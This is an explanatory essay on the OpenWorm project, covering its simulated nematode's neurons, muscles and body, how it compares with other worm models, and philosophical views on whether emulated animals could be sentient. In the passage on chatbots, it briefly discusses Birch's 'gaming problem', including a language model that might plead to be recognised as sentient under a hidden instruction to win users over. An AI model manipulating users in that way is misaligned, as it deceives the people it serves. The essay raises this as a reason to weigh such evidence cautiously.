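# OpenWorm and the moral status of a simulated worm

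## What OpenWorm set out to build and what runs today

OpenWorm is an open-source project, started in 2011 by a loose group of volunteers, to build a working computer model of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil-dwelling nematode worm about one millimetre long. They picked an animal that biologists already knew in unusual detail. The adult hermaphrodite, which makes both eggs and sperm, has 959 body cells, 302 of them neurons. In 1986, after thirteen years of work, John White of the MRC Laboratory in Cambridge published the worm's connectome, the map of all the connections between its neurons. In 2015, *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues) still described the worm as the only organism with a complete connectome.

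The developers' aims are scientific, but because the worm's nervous system is small and well mapped, it also gives philosophers a concrete case for a question usually asked about human brains. If programmers copied an animal's nervous system in software, could the copy be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake? Many philosophers tie that status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

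A simulation is a computer model that reproduces some chosen features of a system. A weather model, for example, reproduces wind and rain but not the smell of wet grass. An emulation is a simulation that reproduces everything the original system does by copying how its parts work. A program that makes a worm shape wriggle convincingly across a screen may still be far from an emulation.

### Origins

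On 1 January 2010, Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, posted a New Year's resolution on Twitter to simulate the whole brain of *C. elegans*. He addressed it to the Whole Brain Catalog, a project that collected data on mouse brains. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, saw the post. Other groups were modelling how the worm crawls, but nobody was making progress on its brain, according to Asterisk's *we can must and will simulate nematode brains*. Larson pitched the idea in a five-minute talk that August. In January 2011 he put out a call for volunteers, and Idili answered by restating his goal. The two of them and Matteo Cantarelli, another software engineer, agreed to start a project. Later that month, according to OpenWorm's own history, Idili came across CyberElegans, a worm simulation that Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin were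 writing in Russia. They joined at once and later developed the project's simulated body.

OpenWorm's developers settled on the mission of creating "the world's first virtual organism in a computer", but they limited how detailed it had to be. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *OpenWorm* that the model needs no more detail than the separate models other researchers have already produced. Its finest level is the ion channel, a protein pore that lets charged atoms through a cell's membrane. The model leaves out most of the chemistry inside the cell, which happens at a finer level. So even the finished version they had in mind in 2018 would have been an emulation only if nothing below the ion channel affected what the worm does. The project also had modest resources, with over 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central source of funding.

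### How the software works

The chain of programs starts with c302, a set of Python scripts that turn the connectome into a network of equations. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), in *c302*, designed it so that a user can choose which neurons to include and how much detail to give them, from units that merely add up their inputs to cells with full branching shapes. The default setting treats each neuron as a single sphere five micrometres across. Its voltage, V, changes as charge crosses the membrane:

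C × dV/dt = current through ion channels + current from synapses + current from gap junctions + any current the user injects

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. At a synapse, the current into the receiving cell rises smoothly with the sender's voltage, because the developers assume that worm neurons send graded signals rather than all-or-nothing spikes. A gap junction is a direct electrical link between two cells, so its current is proportional to the difference in their voltages.

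The network has the worm's wiring, but its neurons are generic. *DD002* (2026), OpenWorm's design document for the neural circuit, says that all 302 neurons share the same four ion channels. The developers took these from a model of the worm's muscle because recordings from actual neurons were scarce. Every chemical synapse also has the same baseline strength, 0.09 nanosiemens. In the model, a neuron that tastes salt differs from one that drives a muscle only in where it sits, what it connects to and whether it excites or inhibits.

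Motor neurons pass current to 95 muscle cells, which lie in four strips along the body wall. As a muscle cell's voltage rises, calcium flows in, and it drains away again with a time constant of about 12 milliseconds. OpenWorm's *DD003* (2026) gives the rule for turning calcium into force:

activation = calcium ÷ maximum calcium, capped at 1

force = activation × maximum force

A muscle cell at half its maximum calcium therefore pulls with half its maximum force. The developers don't model the proteins that bind, drag and release to produce force in real muscle. They rely on a 2008 study by Jordan Boyle and Netta Cohen, who found that the worm's body-wall muscles behave as simple actuators.

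The last program, Sibernetic, computes what the body does. *DD001* (Palyanov and Khayrulin, 2026) describes a worm of roughly 100,000 particles: about 50,000 for the fluid inside the body, 40,000 for the elastic body wall, where springs join neighbouring particles, and 10,000 for the surfaces around it. Activating a muscle stiffens its springs. Sibernetic advances in steps of 20 microseconds. At each step, it predicts where the particles will go, checks whether the fluid has become too dense or too thin, and corrects the pressure until the error is small before moving the particles. Simulating the fluid is worth the computing time because a worm has no bones, so its muscles work against the pressure of the liquid inside it. Early OpenWorm prototypes without that liquid could not crawl properly.

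Information flows along this chain in one direction, from neurons to muscles to body. In 2018, Sarma and colleagues were working on a return path through which forces on the skin would excite the sensory neurons. OpenWorm's *DD019* (2026), the design document for touch, still lists that path as missing. If a user pressed on the simulated skin, its particles would shift and spring back, but no signal would reach a neuron, and the worm would carry on as before. The developers have a version of the circuit that makes a real worm back away from a tap, but according to a note in its code, it "does not produce the correct behavior".

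The network has no senses to set it going, so users have to stimulate it themselves. In the clearest published case, Gleeson and colleagues simulated 39 neurons involved in crawling forwards for five seconds. They injected a steady current into one pair of neurons to keep them active, and rhythmic pulses into the first motor neurons of the chain and the head muscles. They also added links between neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending. Waves of muscle activity then travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm, which showed that the network could pass along a rhythm supplied by the experimenters.

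### The Lego robot

In 2014, a Lego robot brought worm simulation wide press attention, but it ran on different and much simpler software. Tim Busbice, an OpenWorm co-founder, built it using the project's connectome data. Each simulated neuron was a small program that added up incoming signals, giving more weight to those from neurons with which it shared more synapses, and fired once the total passed a threshold. A sonar sensor stood in for the worm's touch-sensitive nose, and other inputs stood in for food and for touch at the front and back of the body. Two wheel motors replaced the muscles of the left and right sides, each turning at a speed that depended on the summed output of that side's motor neurons. Busbice reported that the robot stopped when something came close to its nose, rolled forwards or backwards when he triggered the touch inputs, and moved forwards when he triggered the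 food input.

The robot's resemblance to a worm is easy to overinterpret. A machine with two wheels can go forwards, go back, turn or stop, so much of what it does will resemble something a worm does. A toy car with a bumper switch also stops at walls. Busbice decided which neurons each sensor would excite and how their output would reach the wheels, so some of the resemblance came from his choices. The neurons are a bigger problem. They were of the add-up-and-fire type, which OpenWorm's developers rate in their neural design document as inappropriate for *C. elegans* and fit only for testing the wiring. If a robot with the wrong kind of neuron can move like a worm, then worm-like movement at this coarse level doesn't show that the neurons are the right kind. A better test would be to shuffle the connections at random and see whether the robot still behaved the same way.

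OpenWorm later built its own robot, with nine 3D-printed segments that bend like a snake. Sarma and colleagues present it as a tool for education and outreach.

### The state of the simulation in 2026

A roadmap from February 2026 lists what works and what does not (OpenWorm, 2026). The working model has 302 identical neurons and 95 muscle cells, together 397 of the worm's 959 cells, and a body made of particles. The standard command simulates 15 milliseconds of the worm's life. The software that makes videos of a run has a memory leak and crashes on anything longer than two seconds. Longer runs are possible in principle, since the leak is in the video software and not in the physics simulation, and OpenWorm's website shows a five-second film from an earlier release. The toolbox for automatically comparing simulated movement with real movement is broken.

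The standard run simulates 15 milliseconds, which is closer to the scale of a single muscle twitch than to that of a body wave. Real worms crawl with 0.3 to 0.8 body waves a second, according to the figures Palyanov and Khayrulin use, so one wave takes 1.25 to 3.3 seconds, and the run covers about a hundredth of it or less. When a worm swims, a wave takes about 0.57 seconds, and the run covers under 3 per cent of it. A crawling worm moves less than five micrometres in 15 milliseconds, under half a per cent of its length.

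Yet alongside this run, the roadmap claims that the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency are all within 15 per cent of those of real worms. The run covers only a hundredth of a wave, which is too little to measure frequency, so the figure must come from other, longer runs. Neither of the two 2018 papers that the roadmap cites contains it. Sarma and colleagues report no such comparison and call the level of detail at that point "inadequate for biological research". Gleeson and colleagues recorded muscle activity, not body movement.

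The best support is a set of measurements that Palyanov and Khayrulin reproduce from a third 2018 paper, which they wrote with Larson about the simulated body:

| Measure | Simulated worm | Real worm |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling speed | 0.13–0.15 mm/s | 0.1–0.3 mm/s |
| Crawling waves per second | 0.36–0.37 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Crawling wavelength | 0.62–0.72 mm | 0.65 mm |
| Swimming speed | 0.26–0.41 mm/s | 0.26–0.32 mm/s |
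| Swimming waves per second | 1.76–1.83 | 1.58–1.90 |
| Swimming wavelength | 0.43–0.47 mm | 0.46 mm |

Most of these fall within 15 per cent of the real values or inside the range that biologists have observed, although the fastest simulated swimmer is about 40 per cent too quick. At 0.36 waves a second, one crawling wave lasts nearly three seconds, so these runs were hundreds of times longer than the standard one. They also tested only the body, which was driven by a fixed file of muscle activations, with no part played by the neural network. The 15 per cent claim is therefore believable as a statement about mechanics, meaning that this soft body moves much as a worm does when given suitable muscle signals. It is not evidence that the 302 simulated neurons can produce those signals. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim for the whole system either, because the developers have yet to write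 the scripts that would extract the worm's path and compare it with recordings.

### Planned steps

The roadmap's next scientific step, targeted for September 2026, is to divide the 302 neurons, now identical, into 128 distinct classes. The developers want to estimate which ion channels each class has, and how many, from data on which genes it uses. They would calibrate the method on the 20 or so neurons that have been recorded. They describe the conversion from genes to channels as uncertain and have a fallback ready.

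By December 2026 they aim to add the response to touch and a layer of neuropeptides, both of which depend on those distinct neurons. Neuropeptides are small signalling molecules that can change the activity of neurons without a direct connection between them. The plan includes 31,479 pairings of a peptide with a receptor.

The roadmap does not list either step as delivered. It describes the neuron classes as ready to start once basic infrastructure is complete. That infrastructure, due in June, and the touch and neuropeptide work are both marked "proposed". Because the roadmap dates from February, it is weak evidence of the project's state in the autumn. The newest release on OpenWorm's list of software releases, which runs to March 2026, is a c302 version from December 2025. The developers do not commit to calendar dates for whole phases, which is unsurprising for a project run by volunteers.

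They have named the December milestone "The Worm Can Feel and Modulate". "Feel" here means only sensing touch, as a touch-sensitive lamp does. According to OpenWorm's touch document, a script measures how far the skin particles near a touch neuron have moved from their resting places. A simulated ion channel opens further the more they have moved, following an S-shaped curve, and the current excites the neuron. If all goes well, a tap on the front of a crawling worm will make it reverse within one second, travel at least one body length backwards and then move forwards again. None of the success criteria concerns sentience. The plan also covers the two PVD neurons, which respond to harsh touch that can injure the animal. With these neurons, the simulation would have a working counterpart of nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli. In humans, nociception can occur without pain, for instance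 under general anaesthesia.

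## Whether a computer copy of an animal could matter morally: the main views

*Minds that May Matter*, an undated Harvard Political Review article on OpenWorm, reports opposite answers to this question from three academics. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, said that a simulated animal could never feel anything, just as a simulated waterfall is never wet. A program applies rules that turn inputs into outputs, and Harnad thinks this process is equally mindless whether the output is a weather forecast or the wriggling of a simulated worm. In his view, a copy that flinched from acid exactly as a worm does would only look as if it were suffering.

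Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University who had argued with Harnad about this for decades, thought behaviour was strong evidence of pain. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and we believe them partly because of what they do, such as leaving their hands on hot stoves. He concluded that a sufficiently complex model "would be not importantly different from the real thing". Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist, saw pain as one part of a much older tendency to avoid harm. To his own surprise, his intuition was that even an equation "in some sense feels pain" if it behaves as though it does.

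### Whether feeling survives simulation

Harnad's comparison works because wetness depends on water, but some things survive copying. Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) explains emulation with the example of a PC program that reproduces a Nintendo Game Boy. Someone who plays a game on that program really is playing it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether feeling is more like wetness or the game. People who think it is like the game hold some form of computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for conscious experience, whatever the material.

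In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes an argument by Tyler Bancroft that we have to consider the possibility of consciousness in simulated brains. Neuroscientists generally take consciousness to be a product of the brain, which works through its cells. Those cells obey the laws of physics, so equations can describe them as precisely as anyone likes, and computers can solve those equations. Harnad could accept these premises and still reject the conclusion, because physicists can write equations for a waterfall too. To answer him, a functionalist needs some reason to think that the brain produces feeling by computing, and not by some other physical process that the equations merely describe.

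Harnad also needs to say what a brain has that a program lacks, since brains too take in signals, process them and produce behaviour. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, suggests an answer in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). A program can move from one computer to another because what it does is separable from what the machine is made of. Seth argues that the two can't be cleanly separated in a brain, because neurons are living cells with their own chemistry and energy needs. He also thinks that a brain's most basic job is to keep its body alive by predicting and controlling the body's internal state, and that emotion and mood grow out of this control. If he is right, consciousness may depend on life. In that case, adding detail to OpenWorm would bring it no closer to feeling, because it would still have no living body to sustain.

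Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, call biological views of this kind neither popular nor well motivated, and say nobody has offered compelling empirical support for them. A functionalist could add that programmers might simulate the worm's metabolism along with its neurons. Seth can reply, as with the waterfall, that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive.

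Harnad and Seth differ more over what researchers should do. If Harnad is right, scientists can do whatever they like to a virtual worm, because it cannot be hurt. Seth is less certain, and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He thinks nobody should set out to create it.

Judging by behaviour is problematic because some of it is easy to imitate. Birch describes a robotic patient at Imperial College London that helps to train doctors by grimacing when someone presses on it. No credible theory implies that it feels pain. Dennett's defenders can answer that one programmed grimace is very different from the behaviour of an animal in pain, which may also nurse its wound, learn to avoid whatever caused it and give up food to escape. That seems right to me, but microbes avoid harm too, and the reply leaves open how much organisation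 is enough. In practice, Dennett's view implies that researchers should treat a good enough copy much as they ought to treat the animal.

### From the animal to its copy

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, tries to work out what people should do while this dispute stays open. His central term is "sentience candidate". A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions: it shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and it is rich enough for them to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Calling something a candidate is therefore much weaker than saying that it feels. His argument about emulations runs as follows:

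1. Insects, zebrafish and mice are sentience candidates, partly because of how they behave.
2. Suppose that programmers copy one of these animals' nervous systems neuron by neuron and let the copy control a virtual body or a robot. Suppose too that it shows the same pattern of behaviour that made the animal a candidate.
3. The programmers have then reproduced everything the animal needed for that behaviour. Sentience might depend on something smaller that they left out, but it is a realistic possibility that they have reproduced sentience as well.
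4. It would be wrong to run that risk without considering precautions, so the copy is a sentience candidate too.

The argument does not apply to OpenWorm. Birch says that even a complete emulation of *C. elegans* would not be a candidate, because the living worm isn't one. He classes nematodes as an investigation priority, which means that the current evidence is too weak to make them candidates, but further research could plausibly change that, and human activity affects them in ways that might then call for precautions. He is more concerned about what would follow a success with the worm, and imagines projects called OpenDrosophila, OpenZebrafish and OpenMouse.

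Oddly, a program's status could therefore change even if its code stayed the same. If biologists found strong signs of sentience in living worms, every faithful worm emulation would become a sentience candidate at the same time. Birch can accept this, since candidature depends on the available evidence, and evidence about the worm also applies to its copy.

Birch overstates how far the project had progressed, because he mistakes Busbice's Lego robot for an early OpenWorm emulation. This doesn't weaken the argument, which is about complete emulations.

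### How fine the copy must be

A copy can match an animal at one scale and differ from it at another. Birch points out that a brain has organisation at every scale, from the links between large regions down to events inside single neurons, and that changing the material always changes some of the smallest functions. He therefore thinks the usual question, whether feeling depends on the material, is too simple, and that it is better to ask down to what scale the brain's organisation matters for feeling.

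He calls the coarsest of these views large-scale computational functionalism. On this view, a system could be sentient if it reproduced a general feature of the human brain, even if the details differed a great deal from ours. One such feature is a global workspace, a hub that gathers information from the senses, memory and other systems and broadcasts it back to them.

Detail within a neuron matters even for worms. *C. elegans* steers towards an attractive smell using a single neuron. One part of the neuron's long fibre tracks the side-to-side swing of the head, another tracks the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two internally. OpenWorm's default neuron is a single sphere, so it has no separate parts in which this could happen. Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, raises the possibility that consciousness arises from the way neurons convert information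 between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might have to copy processes well below the level of the whole neuron.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing the question by replacing part of a person's brain with a chip that does the same job, then asking whether their experience has changed. Birch doubts that the answer would tell us much. If some experience disappeared, the chip might have copied the wrong level of detail. If the person noticed no change, their ability to report on their own experience might have gone wrong. Nobody could run the test on a worm, since it depends on what the subject says.

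This uncertainty explains why the animal has the better claim. Birch told 80,000 Hours, a podcast, that he would put the probability of sentience higher in a biological animal than in its software emulation. The reasoning is easy to write down, on the assumption that a copy can feel only if the original does:

chance that the copy feels = chance that the animal feels × chance that the copy includes whatever the feeling depends on

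The last factor is below one as long as there is any doubt about how fine-grained the emulation must be or whether living cells are needed. To use invented numbers, if a fly has a 50 per cent chance of being sentient and its emulation has a 40 per cent chance of including what matters, the emulation has a 20 per cent chance of being sentient, which is lower than the fly's but hardly low enough to ignore.

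### Why a chatbot's behaviour counts for less

Birch gives a lot of weight to behaviour as evidence of sentience in emulated animals, but very little in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of feelings that other people believed. When a model writes that it is lonely, it may feel something, or it may be reproducing what humans find convincing. Birch calls this the gaming problem, which can arise without any intention to deceive. He imagines asking a model for a soldering iron advertisement and receiving a plea to be recognised as sentient. He would consider even that only weak evidence, because the model might have had a hidden instruction to win the user over.

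Birch thinks that if tending a wound is evidence of pain in a mouse, it should also be evidence of pain in a neuron-by-neuron copy of the mouse. A mouse has never read about the signs of pain humans look for, so imitation isn't the best explanation for its behaviour, and the copy would owe its behaviour to the mouse's nervous system. In December 2023, Birch classed both language models and nematodes as investigation priorities.

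He may be too generous to emulations, at least as people actually build them. His warning about gaming applies to designers as well as systems, and an emulation's designers know what behaviour they want. OpenWorm's developers have had to choose many values that nobody has measured, and their planned touch response includes a target for how quickly the worm should reverse. If they adjusted the unmeasured values until the worm met the target, its success would mostly show that the adjustment had worked. It would be stronger evidence if a copy tuned only to crawl also learned to avoid a harmful smell.

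### Sandberg's rule, applied to a worm

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simpler rule in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Under his "principle of analogy", people should treat an emulated animal as though it had the original's mental properties. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said that people would probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so he preferred to be "better safe than sorry". Researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release from the paper's publisher, quotes his call for modellers to "safeguard against software suffering".

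Sandberg's rule covers more cases than Birch's argument, which depends on the copy's behaviour. An emulated mouse brain without a body couldn't tend a wound or show any other behaviour, but Sandberg would still give it the benefit of the doubt.

Leaving out the pain system makes the copy less faithful and useless for studying pain. Sandberg's supporters can reply that many experiments have nothing to do with pain. Harvard Political Review raises a more general worry about giving simulations the benefit of the doubt, which is that restrictions on virtual animals might push scientists back to live ones. That would happen only if the rules for the copies were stricter than the rules for the animals, and Sandberg asks for equal treatment.

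For a worm, however, equal treatment may mean very little protection. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so scientists need no licence under it to experiment on nematodes. The country's 2022 Sentience Act, which makes policymakers consider animal welfare, covers crabs, lobsters and octopuses after a review that Birch led, but not worms. Birch sees the same weakness in Schneider's proposal to give possibly conscious AI the legal protections that other sentient beings have. He points out that where the law does not protect laboratory rats, someone could argue that it need not protect the AI either.

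Sandberg can answer this objection, because his rule depends on what the original animal can feel, not on its legal status. If worms suffer, the law is wrong to leave them unprotected, and a scientist who followed the rule would have obligations to both the worm and its copy. But nobody can use the rule to decide how to treat a worm emulation without some idea of what a worm feels.

### Replacing animals and multiplying them

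Stephen Larson, OpenWorm's co-founder, told Harvard Political Review that the closer the model came to real biology, the more it could serve as "a virtual research animal". Scientists could control each experiment precisely and study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. Birch also finds this attractive, because much brain research involves injuring a living brain to see what changes, and an emulation would let researchers make exact changes without harming an animal. But in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg noted that virtual testing needs accurate simulations, and that developing those will probably require tests on live animals first.

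Because emulations are easy to copy, replacing live animals with them could also increase the expected number that suffer. Suppose a laboratory replaces 50 live mice with 5,000 emulated ones, and that an emulated mouse, if it feels at all, suffers as much as a live one. With a hundred times as many mice, the switch reduces the expected number that suffer only if the chance that an emulated mouse can feel is below 1 per cent. Someone as confident as Harnad that emulations do not feel could put the chance that low, but most people who take computational functionalism seriously could not. Bradley and Saad argue that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to give an emulated human less than a 1 per cent chance of having interests comparable to a person's.

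They also give an example of how little thought this gets. A 2024 study that used a supercomputer to simulate brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease includes the passing remark that virtual interventions, unlike those on living people, have no limitations. Chomanski adds that an emulation would be unusually vulnerable, since anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or copy it.

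### A ban or a licence

According to Birch, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or "indirectly and knowingly risks" doing so. Metzinger fears that people could create vast numbers of miserable beings, perhaps without noticing. Birch compares this with the intensive farming of fast-growing chickens, which would have been far easier for governments to prevent in the 1950s than to reverse now. Gizmodo quotes Metzinger's 2003 argument that the first conscious machines would probably have serious defects, would experience those defects, and would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

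Birch says that some kind of moratorium is probably the safest option, but his main objection to the proposal is its scope. Few AI researchers believe they are about to create sentience, so a ban on "knowingly" risking it would stop almost nobody. A ban that also covered carelessness might apply to most of the AI industry. Governments could instead ban only research with a clear path to a sentience candidate, including neuron-by-neuron emulations of candidate animals. Under Birch's current classification, that ban would cover an emulated fly but not OpenWorm. It would also exclude language models, which have caused most of the public debate.

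His other objection is that a ban would lose a chance to spare live animals from experiments. He told 80,000 Hours that outlawing brain emulation would be a mistake, and that there would be "a certain inconsistency" in stopping it for fear of creating sentience while experiments on clearly sentient animals continued. He prefers licences tied to a code of good practice. Researchers would justify their work to an independent panel, disclose how many possibly sentient artificial systems they were creating and publish any signs of sentience they saw.

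Birch's licences seem hard to apply to OpenWorm's successors, because he designed them for companies. Bradley and Saad name OpenWorm's software among several openly available brain-simulation platforms, without suggesting that any of them is sentient. They observe that a company that owned an emulation could profit by selling its services at scale, whereas open-source systems would spread "in a different manner". They don't specify how, but it is fairly clear in OpenWorm's case, since anyone can download the code, change it and run as many copies as their computers allow. The project already meets much of Birch's demand for openness, since its code and plans are public. A panel could question the developers about their own experiments, but it would have no list of everyone else running the worm.

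## How closely the simulation matches a living worm

No published worm model passes the test of success that Asterisk proposed in 2025. The test requires a simulated worm on simulated agar, the jelly on which laboratories keep nematodes, to behave as a real worm does on real agar. The simulated worm should react as a real one would when someone pokes it or shines a light on it, and small errors should not build up over time until it no longer moves like a worm.

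A model can pass part of the test for the wrong reasons. In 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. They did not know the electrical properties of its neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. The best tests of a worm model therefore use disturbances that its builders did not use to tune it.

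### What the connectome leaves out

Biologists map a connectome by slicing dead tissue and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. The images show which neurons connect, but not how strongly one neuron affects another or how much charge a neuron's membrane stores. David Dalrymple, who ran a separate worm project called Nemaload at MIT, compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with the wires but no component symbols. To measure these values directly, researchers have to place electrodes on individual neurons in a dissected worm, and they can do this for about three neurons at once.

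According to Zanichelli and colleagues, up to 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The 1986 wiring map combined five animals. Since worms with different wiring all crawl and feed, a model may not need every synapse in the right place. But then something else in the worm must make up for the differences, and the model would need that too.

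Worms can also learn to associate a temperature with food and then seek out that temperature, probably by changing the strength of existing connections. A model with fixed connection strengths cannot learn this way. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a test of whether a simulation preserves what a worm has learned. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways, then scan and simulate them. If each simulated worm responded as its original had learned to, the scan would have captured something about that particular animal.

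Neuropeptides form a further network that the wiring diagram does not show. Zanichelli and colleagues report 461 known peptide-receptor pairs. OpenWorm's plan has 31,479 pairings, presumably because it also counts the neurons that each pair could link. If each pairing represents one sender neuron and one receiver neuron, peptides could link about a third of the 90,902 possible sender-receiver pairs among the worm's 302 neurons. Some peptides act within seconds and others over hours. As of 2025, no worm simulation included neuropeptides.

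### Steering towards a smell

The worm's smell-steering neuron combines the swing of the head with the strength of the smell in a way that a simpler model neuron cannot. The worm should steer left if the smell strengthens as its head swings left, and right if the smell weakens.

A point-like neuron has only one voltage, so it has to add the two signals together. Suppose that a swing to the left counts as +1 and a swing to the right as −1, and that a strengthening smell counts as +1 and a weakening one as −1:

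| Head swing | Smell | Sum | Correct steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (+1) | Stronger (+1) | +2 | Left |
| Left (+1) | Weaker (−1) | 0 | Right |
| Right (−1) | Stronger (+1) | 0 | Right |
| Right (−1) | Weaker (−1) | −2 | Left |

If the neuron's output rises with its voltage, the output is highest in the first row and lowest in the last. But the worm needs the same command in those two rows and the opposite command in the rows between them. Changing the connection strengths doesn't help, because the two "left" sums always add up to zero and so do the two "right" sums. No threshold can therefore put both lefts on one side and both rights on the other.

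The real neuron doesn't have this problem because its fibre has separate parts. A modeller could also solve it with several point-like neurons, and the simulated worm might then steer well. But the mechanism would differ from the real worm's, and the difference would show if someone disabled the neuron that does this job in the living animal.

### Failed forecasts

In 2011, Dalrymple expected to finish the worm in two to three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. When another LessWrong user asked for numbers, he gave a 76 per cent chance of a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and a 99.8 per cent chance by the start of 2020. He left the project in 2012.

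Stephen Larson was more cautious, telling CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm had covered only 20 to 30 per cent of the distance to its goal, though he did not say how to measure the rest. In 2025, Asterisk judged that the project had made no substantial progress in the past decade towards a truly scientific whole-brain simulation, and blamed a lack of data.

There is good evidence for that explanation. Researchers have recorded at most about half of the worm's neurons at once. In one of the larger datasets, they filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, capturing some 150 head neurons 1.7 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a 2024 study in which Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for about 20 steps, or 14 seconds. For the type of network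 that improved most with more data, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would take data from about 8,400 worms.

A lack of money accounts for part of the shortage. Dalrymple later said that with $1 million in seed funding he would not have had to cancel his project when he did. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. One reader of *Whole Brain Emulation* compared simulating the worm to landing a rocket upright. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, but SpaceX didn't land a rocket after a launch until 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had tried and failed to land a rocket by 1980, its failure would have been weak evidence that doing so would take centuries.

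Computing power isn't the obstacle to a closer match. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, ran 302-neuron models derived from OpenWorm's on a single brain-inspired Intel chip, 514 to 1,211 times faster than the usual software. They compared the output with another simulator's, not with living worms, so the study doesn't show any gain in realism.

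The remaining possibility is that the task is difficult in principle, because nobody knows which biological details a model needs or whether any list of them would be enough. Lack of data and money can explain the results so far without this difficulty. But the results hardly test whether the difficulty exists, since nobody has yet tried with complete data.

### BAAIWorm and modWorm

The strongest recent models include a path from the body back to the neurons, which OpenWorm's lacks. In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in December 2024, the concentration of virtual food excites sensory neurons, the network drives 96 muscles, and the muscles move the body through a fluid to a place with a different concentration. The worm zigzags towards the food. In modWorm, which Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*,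 seven interchangeable modules cover everything from the voltage of each neuron to the forces that the surroundings exert on the body.

| | BAAIWorm | modWorm (base model) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 136, each divided into compartments under 2 micrometres long | 279, each with a single voltage |
| Body | 3D, made of 3,341 tetrahedra | 2D flexible rod |
| Measured | Wiring, cell shapes, electrical recordings from five neurons | Wiring, number of synapses per connection, map from neurons to muscles |
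| Assumed | Other neurons resemble the recorded ones in their functional group | One conductance for each type of connection; two transmitters always excite and one always inhibits |
| Fitted | Synaptic properties, to match recorded brain activity | No parameters of individual neurons or synapses |

*Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an announcement from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, the institute behind BAAIWorm, describes the network as the entire 302-neuron system. The network probably has 136 neurons, because Zanichelli and colleagues give that figure and list expansion to the full network as future work.

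BAAIWorm has the more realistic neurons, but its connections are its weak point. Zhao and colleagues adjusted them until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in real neurons. The mean squared error in these correlations was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because they tuned the model to match recorded activity, this score mostly measures how well the tuning worked. They also found that removing the neurons' fibres disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement. This fits the view that a neuron's shape matters, but removing a large part of any carefully tuned system is likely to disrupt it.

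modWorm's base model is cruder, but its successes are harder to put down to tuning. Kim and colleagues applied a travelling wave of force to the simulated body and compared its postures with those of living worms. With the force alone, the error was about 20 per cent. When they translated the force into neural activity and let the network move the body, the error fell to 4.6 per cent for forward movement and 3.6 per cent for backward movement, inside the 6.7 per cent range for real worms. In that test the researchers supplied the rhythm. In others they injected only a steady current into neurons that biologists associate with crawling, and the worm moved forwards or backwards as expected. It would be useful to know how much of this survives if someone shuffles the wiring. In later versions they did fit parameters such as synapse strengths to a given movement, so good crawling in those versions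 is weaker evidence.

### Testing a model neuron by neuron

Whole-brain recordings allow a much stricter test of a simulation than crawling does. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate one neuron at a time in a living worm while they recorded calcium, a sign of activity, in the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. Signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict. Some passed in under a second between neurons that had no direct wired connection but did have matching neuropeptides and receptors. The atlas also predicted the brain's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

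To test a simulation, a researcher would stimulate the same neuron in the model and compare which other neurons responded, how strongly and how soon, with the atlas. Modellers could tune the simulation on some pairs of neurons and use it to predict the rest, which would guard against the Hiroshima problem. A model without neuropeptides should do badly on pairs that communicate through them, because its signals could travel between those two neurons only through other neurons.

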